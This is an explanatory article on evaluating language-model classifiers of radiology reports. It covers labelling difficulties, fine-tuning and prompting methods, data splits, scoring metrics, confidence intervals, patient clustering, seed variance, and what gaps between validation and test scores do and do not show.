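# How far held-out test scores can be trusted for language-model classifiers of radiology reports

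## What is a report classifier, and how is it trained and tested?

A report classifier is a language model that reads a radiology report and assigns it one or more labels, such as "fracture present". Radiologists write their reports as free text, and a large hospital accumulates more than a hundred thousand of them in a decade for brain scans alone. Nobody can count or sort these reports by finding until they have been labelled. Developers usually build a classifier by fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained language model on labelled examples of one task. They then test it on reports held out of the training. The score on these held-out reports is often the main evidence that the classifier works, and its reliability depends a good deal on how it was produced.

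### The report and its language

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests a common format. Relevant clinical information comes first, then a body containing the findings and any comparison with earlier scans, then an "impression", which is the radiologist's conclusion. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), British reports should also include clinical details, preferably in the referring doctor's own words, and short reports may do without a conclusion. So the question that prompted the scan often sits in the same document as the answer. An invented wrist X-ray report might run:

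> Request: Fell on outstretched hand. ?fracture
>
> Findings: No acute fracture of the radius. Old healed ulnar fracture, unchanged since March. Faint dark line across the scaphoid.
>
> Impression: Scaphoid fracture cannot be excluded. Repeat films in ten days.

The word "fracture" appears four times in the report, but never in a statement that the patient has a new fracture. A keyword search would still flag the report. A careful human reader would hesitate over the label, because it depends on whether "fracture present" includes old or suspected fractures.

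Negation is the most familiar difficulty. "No fracture or dislocation" rules out both injuries, but "no change in the fracture" means there is one, and "no displaced fracture" doesn't rule out a fracture whose edges still line up. Programs built on hand-written rules misread such phrases. In *PromptRad*, Lin, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested one such program on liver CT reports, and it failed on phrases such as "No imaging evidence of cirrhosis" and on the abbreviation "R/O", for "rule out".

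Hedging is also common. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) counted 14,049 findings in 1,473 chest X-ray reports, and 2,066 of them (about 15%) were tentative. The most common hedging word was "or", ahead of "likely" and "may". Each team has to decide how to label hedged findings. Lin and colleagues treated suspicious findings as positive to avoid missing any. Another team could reasonably do the opposite, and the same model would then get a different score.

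Comparisons with earlier scans cause a subtler problem. "The previously seen effusion has resolved" mentions an effusion (a collection of fluid) that is no longer there. "Appearances unchanged since 3 March" may mean that the finding is present or absent, and the classifier usually does not receive the earlier report that would show which. A finding that the report doesn't mention is also ambiguous. Rabaey and colleagues point out that radiologists leave out findings for brevity, so it may be absent or merely unrecorded. Guidelines do not settle the matter, since only three of the six compared in *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* recommended reporting normal findings.

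### What the labels are for

One use is triage, where the classifier picks out reports that someone should read sooner. In *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports*, a study of brain MRI reports from two London hospitals, Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2025) give the example of consultants checking the abnormal reports of on-call trainees first. The classifier's labels can also be used to find every stroke report for an audit of how well a department follows its stroke protocol, or to train AI models that read the scans themselves, which saves radiologists from going back over thousands of images to label them.

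Classifiers can also track follow-up by finding reports that recommend a further scan, so that staff can check whether it took place. Casey, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review of natural language processing applied to radiology reports*, found studies of this among the 164 they reviewed, though very few of the systems in those studies had reached clinical use. More recently, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, used language models to assign billing codes from radiology reports.

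How serious a mistake is depends on how the classifier is used. A missed stroke in a triage queue can delay a patient's care, while a few missed strokes in an audit of thousands of reports may only shift a percentage slightly.

### Fine-tuning a BERT-type model

Many report classifiers are still based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers first train it without labels by blanking out words in a large body of text and having it fill them in, which teaches it a good deal of grammar and word meaning. Some teams then repeat this step on hospital reports before they fine-tune. Agarwal and colleagues did this with 194,467 unlabelled reports, and mean balanced accuracy (defined below) rose from 95.3% to 97.0% on held-out reports from the hospital that supplied the labels.

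Fine-tuning itself goes as follows. Software cuts the report into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special classification token in front. The model converts every token into a list of numbers that reflects its context, so that "fracture" after "no" gets different numbers from "fracture" after "displaced". The list for the classification token, 768 numbers long in a typical model, serves as a summary of the whole report. A new final layer turns this summary into a single number *z* for each finding, and a standard function squeezes *z* into a probability:

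*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training compares *p* with the reference label *y*, the label treated as correct, which a radiologist or sometimes another model has supplied. Here *y* is 1 for present and 0 for absent. The penalty for a mismatch is

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If a finding is present and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training program calculates how each weight in the network affected the loss, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Training usually takes several passes through all the training reports, called epochs. After training, a threshold, often 0.5, converts each probability into "present" or "absent". Each finding has its own probability, so one report can have several labels.

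Many BERT-type models accept only a limited length of text, and the one in *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2025) took at most 256 tokens. If the software cuts off the excess, a long report loses its end, where the impression normally appears.

### Fine-tuning a larger generative model

Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, produce text one token at a time and may have tens of billions of weights. Adjusting all of them takes more computing power than most hospitals have. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small correction. For example, a table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to *W* the product of two thin tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together these hold 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the original. *Scaling Down to Scale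 Up* trained a similar share, 1.67 million weights in a model of 440 million.

Developers can attach a classification layer to the adapted model, as with BERT, or train the model to write the labels as text. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared both methods in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*. They used Gemma 3, a 12-billion-weight model, to recognise four categories of bleeding inside the skull, from acute to chronic, in head CT reports. They trained both versions on 2,000 real reports that a larger model, GPT-4o, had labelled. On 100 test reports, the version that wrote "Yes" or "No" for each category reached an average F1 score of 0.845, compared with 0.792 for the version with a classification layer and 0.667 for Gemma without fine-tuning. But the written answers came without probabilities, so nobody could adjust a threshold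 afterwards.

Smaller models can score higher than larger ones. *Leveraging Language Models for Automated Label Generation in Traumatic Brain Injury* (Cai, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) compared BERT-type models with larger generative models on head CT reports. The best BERT-type model reached an F1 score of 0.92, and the best LoRA-tuned generative model reached 0.87. The study had only 444 labelled reports, and the BERT-type model had additional training on unlabelled reports of the same kind.

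### Prompting without fine-tuning

A generative model can also classify reports without further training. The user writes a prompt that lists the findings, defines the labels and may include a few worked examples. In *MOSAIC*, Schiavone, Fraccaro and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning for a small medical model on a public set of English chest X-ray reports. The model's F1 score was 55% with instructions alone, 59% with three examples in the prompt and 88% after fine-tuning on reports from the same set.

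Larger models need fewer labelled examples. In the London study, Llama 3.0 with 70 billion weights and six examples in its prompt scored 97.1% on held-out reports, level with the best BERT-type models. But the prompt had to be developed first. Using a smaller model, Agarwal and colleagues raised balanced accuracy from 86.4% to 94.9% by rewording the prompt and adding examples. Minor changes of phrasing also lowered the large model's score by up to 2.3 percentage points. Prompting therefore avoids the need for labelled reports for fine-tuning, but they are still needed to choose a prompt and test the result.

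### Splitting the reports

Suppose a hospital has 4,000 labelled reports and the finding of interest is present in 400 of them, a prevalence of 10%. The developers randomly split the reports into 2,800 for training, 600 for validation and 600 for testing. They split the positive and negative reports separately so that the prevalence is 10% in each set.

Only the training set is used to adjust the model's weights. A model with millions of weights can keep improving on those 2,800 reports long after it has stopped learning anything general, because it starts to fit quirks of those reports, such as one radiologist's favorite phrase. This is called overfitting, and it cannot be detected from the training score.

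Developers use the validation set to choose between versions of a model. They save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at intervals during training, score each copy on the 600 validation reports and keep the best. Agarwal and colleagues trained for ten epochs and kept the weights from the point where validation balanced accuracy was highest. Mansuri and colleagues trained their models with a classification layer for up to 40 epochs, but stopped early if the validation score had not improved for ten. Developers also use validation scores to choose other settings, including the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights), the threshold and the wording of a prompt.

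Developers choose the model that does well on the validation reports, so its validation score tends to overstate how well it will do on new ones. They therefore score the chosen model on a test set of reports that they didn't use to fit or choose it. This only works if they leave the test set alone until their choices are final.

When there are few labelled reports, a three-way split leaves little in each part. Cross-validation makes fuller use of them. In five-fold cross-validation, developers divide the reports into five equal parts and train five models, each on a different four parts, then score each model on the part left out of its training. Every report is held out once, and the average of the five scores describes the training method more than any single model. Cai and colleagues scored their classifiers this way; a 15% test set would have contained only 67 of their 444 reports. Developers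 can also use cross-validation to replace only the validation set and keep a separate test set. Agarwal and colleagues set aside 545 of 2,724 labelled reports for testing, ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest, and then scored all five models on the 545.

### Reading the scores

In the invented example, the chosen checkpoint meets the 600 test reports with this result:

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
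|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier answers "present" | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Classifier answers "absent" | 6 | 516 | 522 |
| Total | 60 | 540 | 600 |

The 54 are true positives and the 516 are true negatives. The 24 are false positives, or false alarms, and the 6 are false negatives, or misses. All the usual scores are calculated from these four numbers. The last column below gives the scores of a useless program that always answers "absent".

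| Score | Calculation | Classifier | Always "absent" |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | (54 + 516) / 600 | 95% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 54 / 60 | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | 516 / 540 | 95.6% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 54 / 78 | 69% | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | (90% + 95.6%) / 2 | 92.8% | 50% |
| F1 score | 2 × 54 / (2 × 54 + 24 + 6) | 78% | 0% |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. It can make a poor classifier look good when a finding is uncommon, and here the useless program scores only five points lower than the classifier. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of truly positive reports that the classifier labels positive. The 90% sensitivity here is a rough figure because it is based on just 60 reports. Specificity is the share of truly negative reports that the classifier labels negative. Balanced accuracy is the average of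 sensitivity and specificity, and the useless program's is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flagged reports that really contain the finding, which matters to whoever has to act on the flags. Here it is 69%, well below the specificity of 95.6%, because negative reports outnumber positive ones nine to one. Even a 4.4% false-alarm rate therefore produces 24 false flags alongside 54 correct ones. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, so it is low if either is low. It is calculated without the 516 true negatives. For classifiers with several labels, researchers often report a macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each finding, or a weighted F1, in which more common findings count for more.

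All of these scores depend on the threshold. Lowering it would probably recover some of the six misses but cause more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a measure that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive report above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC does not guarantee good labels. The classification-layer model of Mansuri and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.968 but an F1 of 0.792, because it ranked the reports well but the default threshold of 0.5 was the wrong point at which to separate positives from negatives.

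## What does a score on a random test set estimate?

The classifier in the invented example labelled 570 of its 600 test reports correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Those reports already had labels, so the accuracy is useful only as an estimate of how often the classifier would be right about other reports. The test score is an unbiased estimate of the model's average score on the population of interest if the test reports are independent draws from that population and played no part in development.

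An unbiased estimate is right on average over many imagined test sets. Suppose the classifier has a probability *p* of labelling a randomly drawn report correctly. If each test report is scored 1 when the classifier gets it right and 0 when it doesn't, each score has an expected value of *p*, and so does their average, which is the test accuracy. As Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau explain in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), this holds for a test set of any size, provided the model is fixed. But an estimate from only twenty reports is imprecise, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% will often score 90% or 100% on them.

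Sensitivity and specificity work the same way, as averages over the positive and negative reports respectively. The F1 score isn't a simple average, so even its mean over many small random test sets can differ slightly from the F1 score on all the reports they were drawn from.

### When the conditions fail

A random split makes the test reports a fair sample of the collection that the developers split, so the score estimates performance on that collection, which may differ from performance on other reports. In *Deep Learning-Based Natural Language Processing in Radiology* (2021), Olthof, van Ooijen and Cornelissen trained classifiers to find pulmonary infiltrates (lung shadowing, as in pneumonia) in Dutch chest X-ray and CT reports. The reports came from the first two weeks of March and of April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and a random fifth of them formed the test set. The scores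 therefore estimate performance on reports from those four weeks. A hospital that wants to use the classifier in an ordinary year needs an estimate for ordinary-year reports, which testing more reports from the same weeks would not provide. Random splits can overestimate performance even on new samples from similar sources, as Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues found across seven language tasks in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020).

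The test reports must also play no part in development. If developers use the test set to choose between models, its score tends to be too high, just as a validation score does. The score also tends to be too high if a model has trained on a near-copy of a test report, because it may have memorized the label. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024, lists both test-set reuse and dependence between training and test sets among the recurring concerns.

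When the test reports are not independent of each other, the score is still right on average, but its stated margin of error is too small. If one patient supplies five reports, for example, the classifier will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong. The score therefore varies more from one test set to another than the usual formula implies.

### The margin of error

The standard error is the typical distance between a test score and the value it estimates. One right-or-wrong answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n*, and taking the square root gives

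SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The true *p* is unknown, so the formula uses the observed score instead. For the accuracy of 95% on 600 reports, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 600), or about 0.9 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 93.3% to 96.7%. The confidence level means that, over many test sets, about 95% of intervals calculated this way should contain the true value. Halving the width takes four times as many reports, because *n* is under a square root.

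This simple interval breaks down for small samples and for scores near 100%. If a classifier found 60 out of 60 positive reports, its standard error would be zero, as if its sensitivity were certainly perfect. The Wilson interval avoids the problem. It contains every candidate value of *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from the candidate value instead of the observed one. Writing *p̂* for the observed score and *z* for 1.96, its two ends are

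[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 60 out of 60 this gives 94% to 100%. For the invented example it gives:

| Score | Reports | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 570 / 600 | 95% | 93.0% to 96.5% |
| Specificity | 516 / 540 | 95.6% | 93.5% to 97.0% |
| Sensitivity | 54 / 60 | 90% | 79.9% to 95.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 54 / 78 | 69% | 58% to 78% |

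Researchers disagree somewhat about when the simple interval is adequate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language-model tests with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and a report classifier's sensitivity is often estimated from fewer positive reports than that.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how such intervals behave on medical data. They took 19 models on each of 12 image-classification tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs and treated that distribution as the truth. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets from it and counted how often each type of interval contained the true score. With only ten cases, Wilson intervals for accuracy contained it about 95% of the time,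 compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap, a common resampling method (described below). The difference hardly mattered beyond about 25 cases. Intervals for balanced accuracy needed about 150 cases to be as reliable as those for accuracy were with 50, and most of the bad failures occurred where some classes were rare. The models classified images, but developers calculate the same scores for report classifiers.

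Many researchers report scores without confidence intervals. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined 221 papers from 2023 on outlining structures in medical images and found that only one reported any.

### Why the number of positives sets the limit

The interval for sensitivity is more than four times as wide as the one for accuracy, although both come from the same test, because sensitivity is calculated from only the 60 positive reports. Another thousand negatives would not narrow it. The small number of positives also limits the precision of balanced accuracy. In the invented example, its standard error is about 2 points, and the 60 positives account for 95% of its variance.

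Developers need roughly 380 positive reports to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 3 percentage points. At a prevalence of 10%, a random test set would need about 3,800 reports to include that many positives. At a prevalence of 1%, a test set of 600 would contain about six positives, and a classifier that found all six would have a Wilson interval for sensitivity of 61% to 100%.

Olthof and colleagues had two test sets of similar size, one of 494 reports on limb injuries and one of 452 chest reports. About 180 of the injury reports (36%) were positive, but only about 70 of the chest reports (16%) were. A sensitivity of 90% would therefore have a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points on the injury reports and 7 on the chest reports.

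One remedy is to add extra positive reports to the test set. This works for estimating sensitivity if the extra reports are a random sample of all positives, though accuracy and PPV then need reweighting to the real prevalence. Such a sample is hard to get. A keyword search for "fracture" will find mostly plainly worded reports, which are probably easier to classify.

### Several reports from one patient

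A patient with a broken wrist may have one X-ray on the day of the injury, another in plaster and a third six weeks later. The three reports describe the same fracture, often in the same phrases. If the classifier misreads "healing fracture in satisfactory position" once, it will probably do so again, so three reports from one patient provide less information about its accuracy than three from different patients.

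Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, a formula due to Leslie Kish that *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models for cultural values, also cites:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the average number of reports per patient, and *ρ* is the correlation between the classifier's results on two reports from the same patient. The effective sample size is the number of reports divided by the design effect. Suppose the 600 test reports came from 200 patients with three each, and *ρ* were 0.5. The design effect would be 2, so the 600 reports would give as much information as 300 independent ones. The margin on accuracy would grow from about 1.7 points to 2.5. If a few patients have far more reports than the rest, the effective sample size is smaller than the one calculated from the average.

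The correlation within clusters has to be estimated from the data because it varies widely. Miller adjusted standard errors for clustering on two reading tests in which several questions concern the same passage. The adjustment tripled the standard error on one test and increased it by only 10% on the other. André and colleagues left clustering out of their experiments but warn that ignoring it will generally make intervals too narrow when patients contribute several images.

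A patient-level bootstrap deals with the problem directly, and also works for scores such as F1 that have no simple formula. It needs only the classifier's stored answers and no retraining:

1. List the patients in the test set. Suppose there are 200.
2. Draw 200 patients from the list at random, putting each one back after drawing, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Take all the reports of every patient drawn, counting them twice if the patient came up twice, and calculate the score.
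4. Repeat several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

Resampling whole patients rather than single reports avoids treating a patient's reports as independent. If the classifier gets all of a patient's reports wrong, those errors are included or left out together.

The bootstrap needs enough patients to be reliable. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for a related adjustment, below which error estimates tend to be too small. For sensitivity, only patients with a positive report count, and 60 positive reports might come from only 25 patients. The bootstrap also fails on a perfect score, since every resample of 60 correct answers is again 100% correct. A Wilson interval based on the number of patients is safer in that case.

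All of this requires knowing which reports come from the same patient. Olthof and colleagues' anonymised data held only report text and labels, so they could not have grouped reports by patient. A coded patient number would be enough. Developers also need it to avoid putting one patient's reports in both the training and test sets, an overlap that can bias the score itself.

### Test reports, training reports and random seeds

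So far the classifier has been fixed and only the test reports have varied. If the developers started again, they might also draw different training reports or use a different random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. In fine-tuning, the seed typically determines the starting weights of the new layers and the order of the training reports, so changing it can produce a different classifier from the same data.

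The effect of the random seed varies widely between tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a BERT-type model, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on one task and 18 on another, which had a fairly small training set. Individual answers can also change when the overall score barely does. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation was 0.24 points, but two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average. At that rate, two equally accurate report classifiers would disagree on about 30 of 600 reports.

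Larger models' scores can also vary with the random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used low-rank adaptation to train a model to reason in Greek and repeated one run with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They estimated the margin of error from testing on 1,000 questions at about 3.4 points, so the difference between seeds was the larger source of uncertainty. Three runs are very few, but the pattern looks more like an occasional failed run than consistent variation between seeds.

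Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found the opposite pattern. They repeated training 200 times for each source of variation on five tasks, two of them with BERT. Redrawing the data caused the most variation, and changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. The variation from redrawing was close to what the standard-error formula predicts from the size of the test set alone. The two findings are compatible because seeds matter most when training sometimes fails, while a small test set makes the choice of test reports matter most.

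Which variation to report depends on how the score will be used. A hospital about to install one trained classifier needs to know the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test reports. Researchers who recommend a training method, and hospitals that plan to retrain every year, also need evidence that the method works with other seeds and other training reports.

Confusing the two can make a result look far too precise. Suppose the developers in the invented example train with five seeds, and the five classifiers get between 568 and 572 of the 600 test reports right. They might publish an accuracy of "95.0% ± 0.3". But all five classifiers were tested on the same 600 reports. If those reports happen to be easy, all five scores are too high, and the standard error from the choice of reports is still 0.9 points. Eve and colleagues show formally that averaging over more seeds on one split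 reduces the noise specific to each run but not the noise the runs share. In the London study of brain MRI reports, the five models from cross-validation were all tested on the same 545 reports, so the spread of their scores does not measure the effect of choosing those reports either.

Significance tests can also ignore the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test reports. Olthof and colleagues trained each type of model on 84 different selections from their injury reports, scored every version on the same 494 test reports and compared the types with *t*-tests. The tests suggest that BERT's advantage was consistent across those training selections, though the selections overlapped heavily. They don't show whether the advantage would hold on a different 494 reports.

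### Why "plus or minus" across folds is not the answer

In cross-validation, the spread of scores across folds reflects more than the choice of test reports. If a hospital divides 4,000 reports into five folds, each score comes from a different 800 reports, but also from a model with a different training set and often a different seed, so the standard deviation of the five scores mixes all three sources of variation. It also describes the scatter of scores from 800 reports, while the published average draws on all 4,000. And a standard deviation calculated from five numbers can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

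Dividing by √5 doesn't give a valid standard error for the average, because that step assumes five independent results. Any two of the five models share three quarters of their training reports, and every report that tests one model helps to train the other four. Pooling all the held-out answers and applying the ordinary formula isn't safe either. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated this with 90 cases and 1,000 input variables. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. That is a harsh setting, and the intervals should be more reliable with thousands of reports, but a single round of cross-validation offers no general way to check. Bates and colleagues cite a proof that it can't give an unbiased estimate of the variance.

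They also prove that, for a standard linear model, the cross-validation average is a better estimate of the training method's average performance than of the finished model's performance. A hospital usually wants to know about the finished model.

Cross-validation is still useful when labels are scarce. Eve and colleagues repeated random splits up to 20 times, including with BERT-type models fine-tuned on customer reviews, and on real data this improved precision by as much as having up to about 11 times as many test cases would. Repetition also showed that XLM-RoBERTa occasionally failed to learn, which made its average slightly lower than BERT's even though it beat BERT on most single splits. Purpose-built methods, such as the one in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023), give a margin of error around the average. A separate test set with a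 Wilson interval or a patient-level bootstrap is simpler for evaluating one finished classifier.

### What a sound random split does establish

If the conditions are met and the score has a proper interval, a random test set estimates how well a classifier labels more reports of the same kind. In the invented example, those are reports from the same hospital and period, with the same mix of scans and labelling rules. The score rules out mere memorisation of the training reports and estimates how many errors to expect while the kind of report and the labelling rules stay the same.

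It also allows a fair comparison of models on such reports, because every model is tested on the same cases. Suppose a second classifier gets 558 of the 600 right, or 93%, against the first classifier's 95%. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of −0.7 to 4.7 points, which includes zero. But most reports are easy or hard for both models, and comparing the models report by report, as Miller recommends, removes this shared variation. If only the first classifier is right on 20 reports and only the second on 8, the difference is still 2 points, but its interval narrows to between 0.3 and 3.7 points.

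Smaller differences need much larger test sets. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference. The classification papers had a median of 500 test images, and the best method typically led the next by 1 point of accuracy. Using typical rates of agreement between models, the study estimated that 86% of these papers had more than a 5% chance of identifying the wrong method as best. Supporting a 1-point lead would take at least 4,000 images.

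A clearly higher score on a random test set shows only that a classifier is better on reports like those in the set. Søgaard and colleagues removed one layer from a program that tags words by part of speech. The program then did worse on random splits of the original newspaper text but better on articles from a different news agency.

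## What does a gap between validation and test scores mean?

The validation-to-test gap is a model's validation score minus its test score. If the checkpoint that scored 95% on the 600 test reports had scored 96.5% on the 600 validation reports, its gap would be 1.5 points. Developers can't safely infer from a small gap that a model generalises, or from a large one that it has overfitted, though they often do.

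A gap between validation and test scores usually comes from chance or from the way developers chose the model. Overfitting to the training reports barely changes this gap because it lowers both scores together. It leaves the training score well above both.

### How large a gap chance can produce

The validation and test sets contain different reports, so each score has its own sampling error. For a model that played no part in choosing either set, the two errors are independent and their variances add:

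SE(gap) = √(0.965 × 0.035 / 600 + 0.95 × 0.05 / 600) ≈ 0.0116

The standard error is therefore about 1.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.8 to 3.8 points. If the model's true accuracy were the same on both kinds of report, a gap of at least 1.5 points in either direction would occur by chance about one time in five. Each set would need about 1,400 reports for a 1.5-point gap to be just distinguishable from zero.

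Gaps in sensitivity are even noisier. With 60 positive reports in each set and a sensitivity of about 90%, the standard error of the gap is 5.5 points, so even a 10-point drop from validation to test could be due to chance. Chance can also push the test score above the validation score, so a higher test score is no reason for suspicion.

### Why the chosen version looks better than it is

The calculation so far leaves out selection. Each version's validation score is its true accuracy plus some luck, and developers who keep the version with the highest score tend to keep one that was lucky. That luck doesn't carry over to new reports, so the version's test score tends to be lower.

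Suppose developers compare 20 checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 95%, and each validation score has a standard error of 0.89 points. If the errors were independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 20 scores would on average be 1.7 points (1.87 standard errors) too high. Picking the checkpoint with the highest score could by itself produce the whole gap in the example.

In practice the errors are correlated, because every checkpoint meets the same 600 reports and tends to fail on the same hard ones. If the correlation between any two versions' errors is *ρ*, the luck of version *i*, in standard errors, can be written as

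√*ρ* × *C* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *U*ᵢ

Here *C* is luck that all the versions share and *U*ᵢ is luck specific to version *i*. The shared luck changes every score equally, so it doesn't affect which version scores highest, and it averages to zero. The expected excess therefore comes only from the specific luck and is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). At *ρ* = 0.8 this factor is 0.45, and the excess falls from 1.7 points to about 0.7.

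| Equally good versions compared | Expected excess, in standard errors | In points, independent errors | In points, *ρ* = 0.8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Developers can estimate *ρ* by correlating two versions' right and wrong answers across the validation reports. The correlation will probably be high between neighbouring checkpoints from one training run, and lower between a BERT-type model and a prompted generative model. The excess is also smaller when the versions differ in quality, because a clearly better version doesn't need luck to score highest. Selecting on sensitivity is riskier than selecting on accuracy, because sensitivity is measured only on the positive reports. With 60 positive reports and *ρ* = 0.8, validation would overstate the sensitivity of the top-scoring of 20 equally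 good versions by about 3 points.

Developers use validation scores mainly to rank versions of a model, so an inflated score matters little by itself, as Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) point out in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They worry more that tuning will replace a good version with a worse one that scored higher on the validation set by chance, which they call overtuning. They looked for it in seven published collections of tuning runs, mostly on tabular data rather than text. In about 60% of the runs, the final choice was at least as good on the test set as every earlier choice. In about 10%, tuning ended with a model worse than the one it had started from. These shares leave out the many runs in which tuning hardly improved the test score at all. The rates also varied widely between collections, so they are a poor guide to how often overtuning happens with report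 classifiers.

It is less clear whether longer tuning widens the gap, because two earlier studies described by Schneider and colleagues disagree. Fabris and Freitas (2019) found gaps mostly on datasets of 1,000 cases or fewer, and no significant link with the number of tuning steps. Schröder and colleagues (2025) used 64 datasets and did find a link when the tuning program used earlier validation scores to decide what to try next. Larger validation sets reduced the part of the gap caused by choosing the top-scoring model, but the part caused by this feedback could persist.

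### Nested cross-validation

When there are too few labelled reports for a separate test set, developers can keep selection out of the final score with nested cross-validation, which puts one cross-validation inside another. With 4,000 labelled reports and 20 candidate settings, the steps are:

1. Divide the reports into five parts and set one part of 800 aside.
2. Run five-fold cross-validation on the other 3,200 reports for each of the 20 settings, and pick the setting with the best average score.
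3. Train a model with that setting on all 3,200 reports and score it on the 800.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, choosing the setting afresh each time, and average the five scores.

The reports used to score a model in step 3 played no part in choosing its setting. A common shortcut is to stop after step 2 and publish the best average, which is biased upwards in the same way as the best validation score.

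The full procedure takes 505 training runs, compared with 20 for a single three-way split. The result measures the method of choosing and training a model, because the five rounds may produce five different settings. To get a model to install, the hospital repeats step 2 on all 4,000 reports and trains once more with the best setting, but this final model has not been tested directly.

### Why a gap near zero proves little

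A small gap is weak evidence of generalisation for a simple algebraic reason. Let *a* be the accuracy that the hospital wants to know, *b* any error in the estimate that both sets share, *s* the excess from selection, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the chance errors. Then

validation score = *a* + *b* + *s* + *e*₁

test score = *a* + *b* + *e*₂

gap = *s* + *e*₁ − *e*₂

Both *a* and *b* cancel, so the gap does not depend on how good the classifier is or on whether the shared error is zero or 15 points.

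A random split is likely to make the shared error large, because both sets come from the same hospital, with the same report templates and labelling habits, and often the same patients. Suppose the staff who labelled the wrist X-rays counted old healed fractures as "fracture present", although the hospital wants to find new ones. The classifier learns their rule, and its answers are marked correct in both sets. It could have reassuring scores of 95.1% and 95.0% and still flag healed fractures every day. With the same scores, it could also be 80% accurate at a hospital whose radiologists word their reports differently.

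| Cause | Usual effect on the gap | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Either direction, up to 2 or 3 points with 600 reports in each set | Standard error of the gap |
| Choosing the best version on the validation set | Validation score higher, often by a point or so | Count of versions compared; untouched test set or nested cross-validation |
| Overfitting to the training reports | Little or none | Training score compared with validation score |
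| Repeated use of the test set | Gap shrinks | Log of every test run; new test set |
| Validation and test reports from different periods or scan types | Either direction, sometimes large | Dates, scan types and prevalence in each set |
| Same patients or near-identical text in all three sets | Little or none | Search for repeats; split by patient |
| Same labelling errors in all three sets | Little or none | Expert relabelling of a sample |
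| Different reports at another hospital | None | External test |

The problems that matter most to a hospital mostly don't affect the gap between validation and test scores. A large gap is still worth investigating, particularly if it is several standard errors wide, because the split may not have been random or the two sets may have been prepared differently.

### What happens when developers reuse a test set

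Suppose the developers see the 95%, change the learning rate, test again and keep whichever version does better. They are now selecting on the test set as well, which inflates its score and narrows the gap, so the model looks more trustworthy. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this adaptive overfitting and explains that a test set is no longer a true test set once information from it has reached the modeller.

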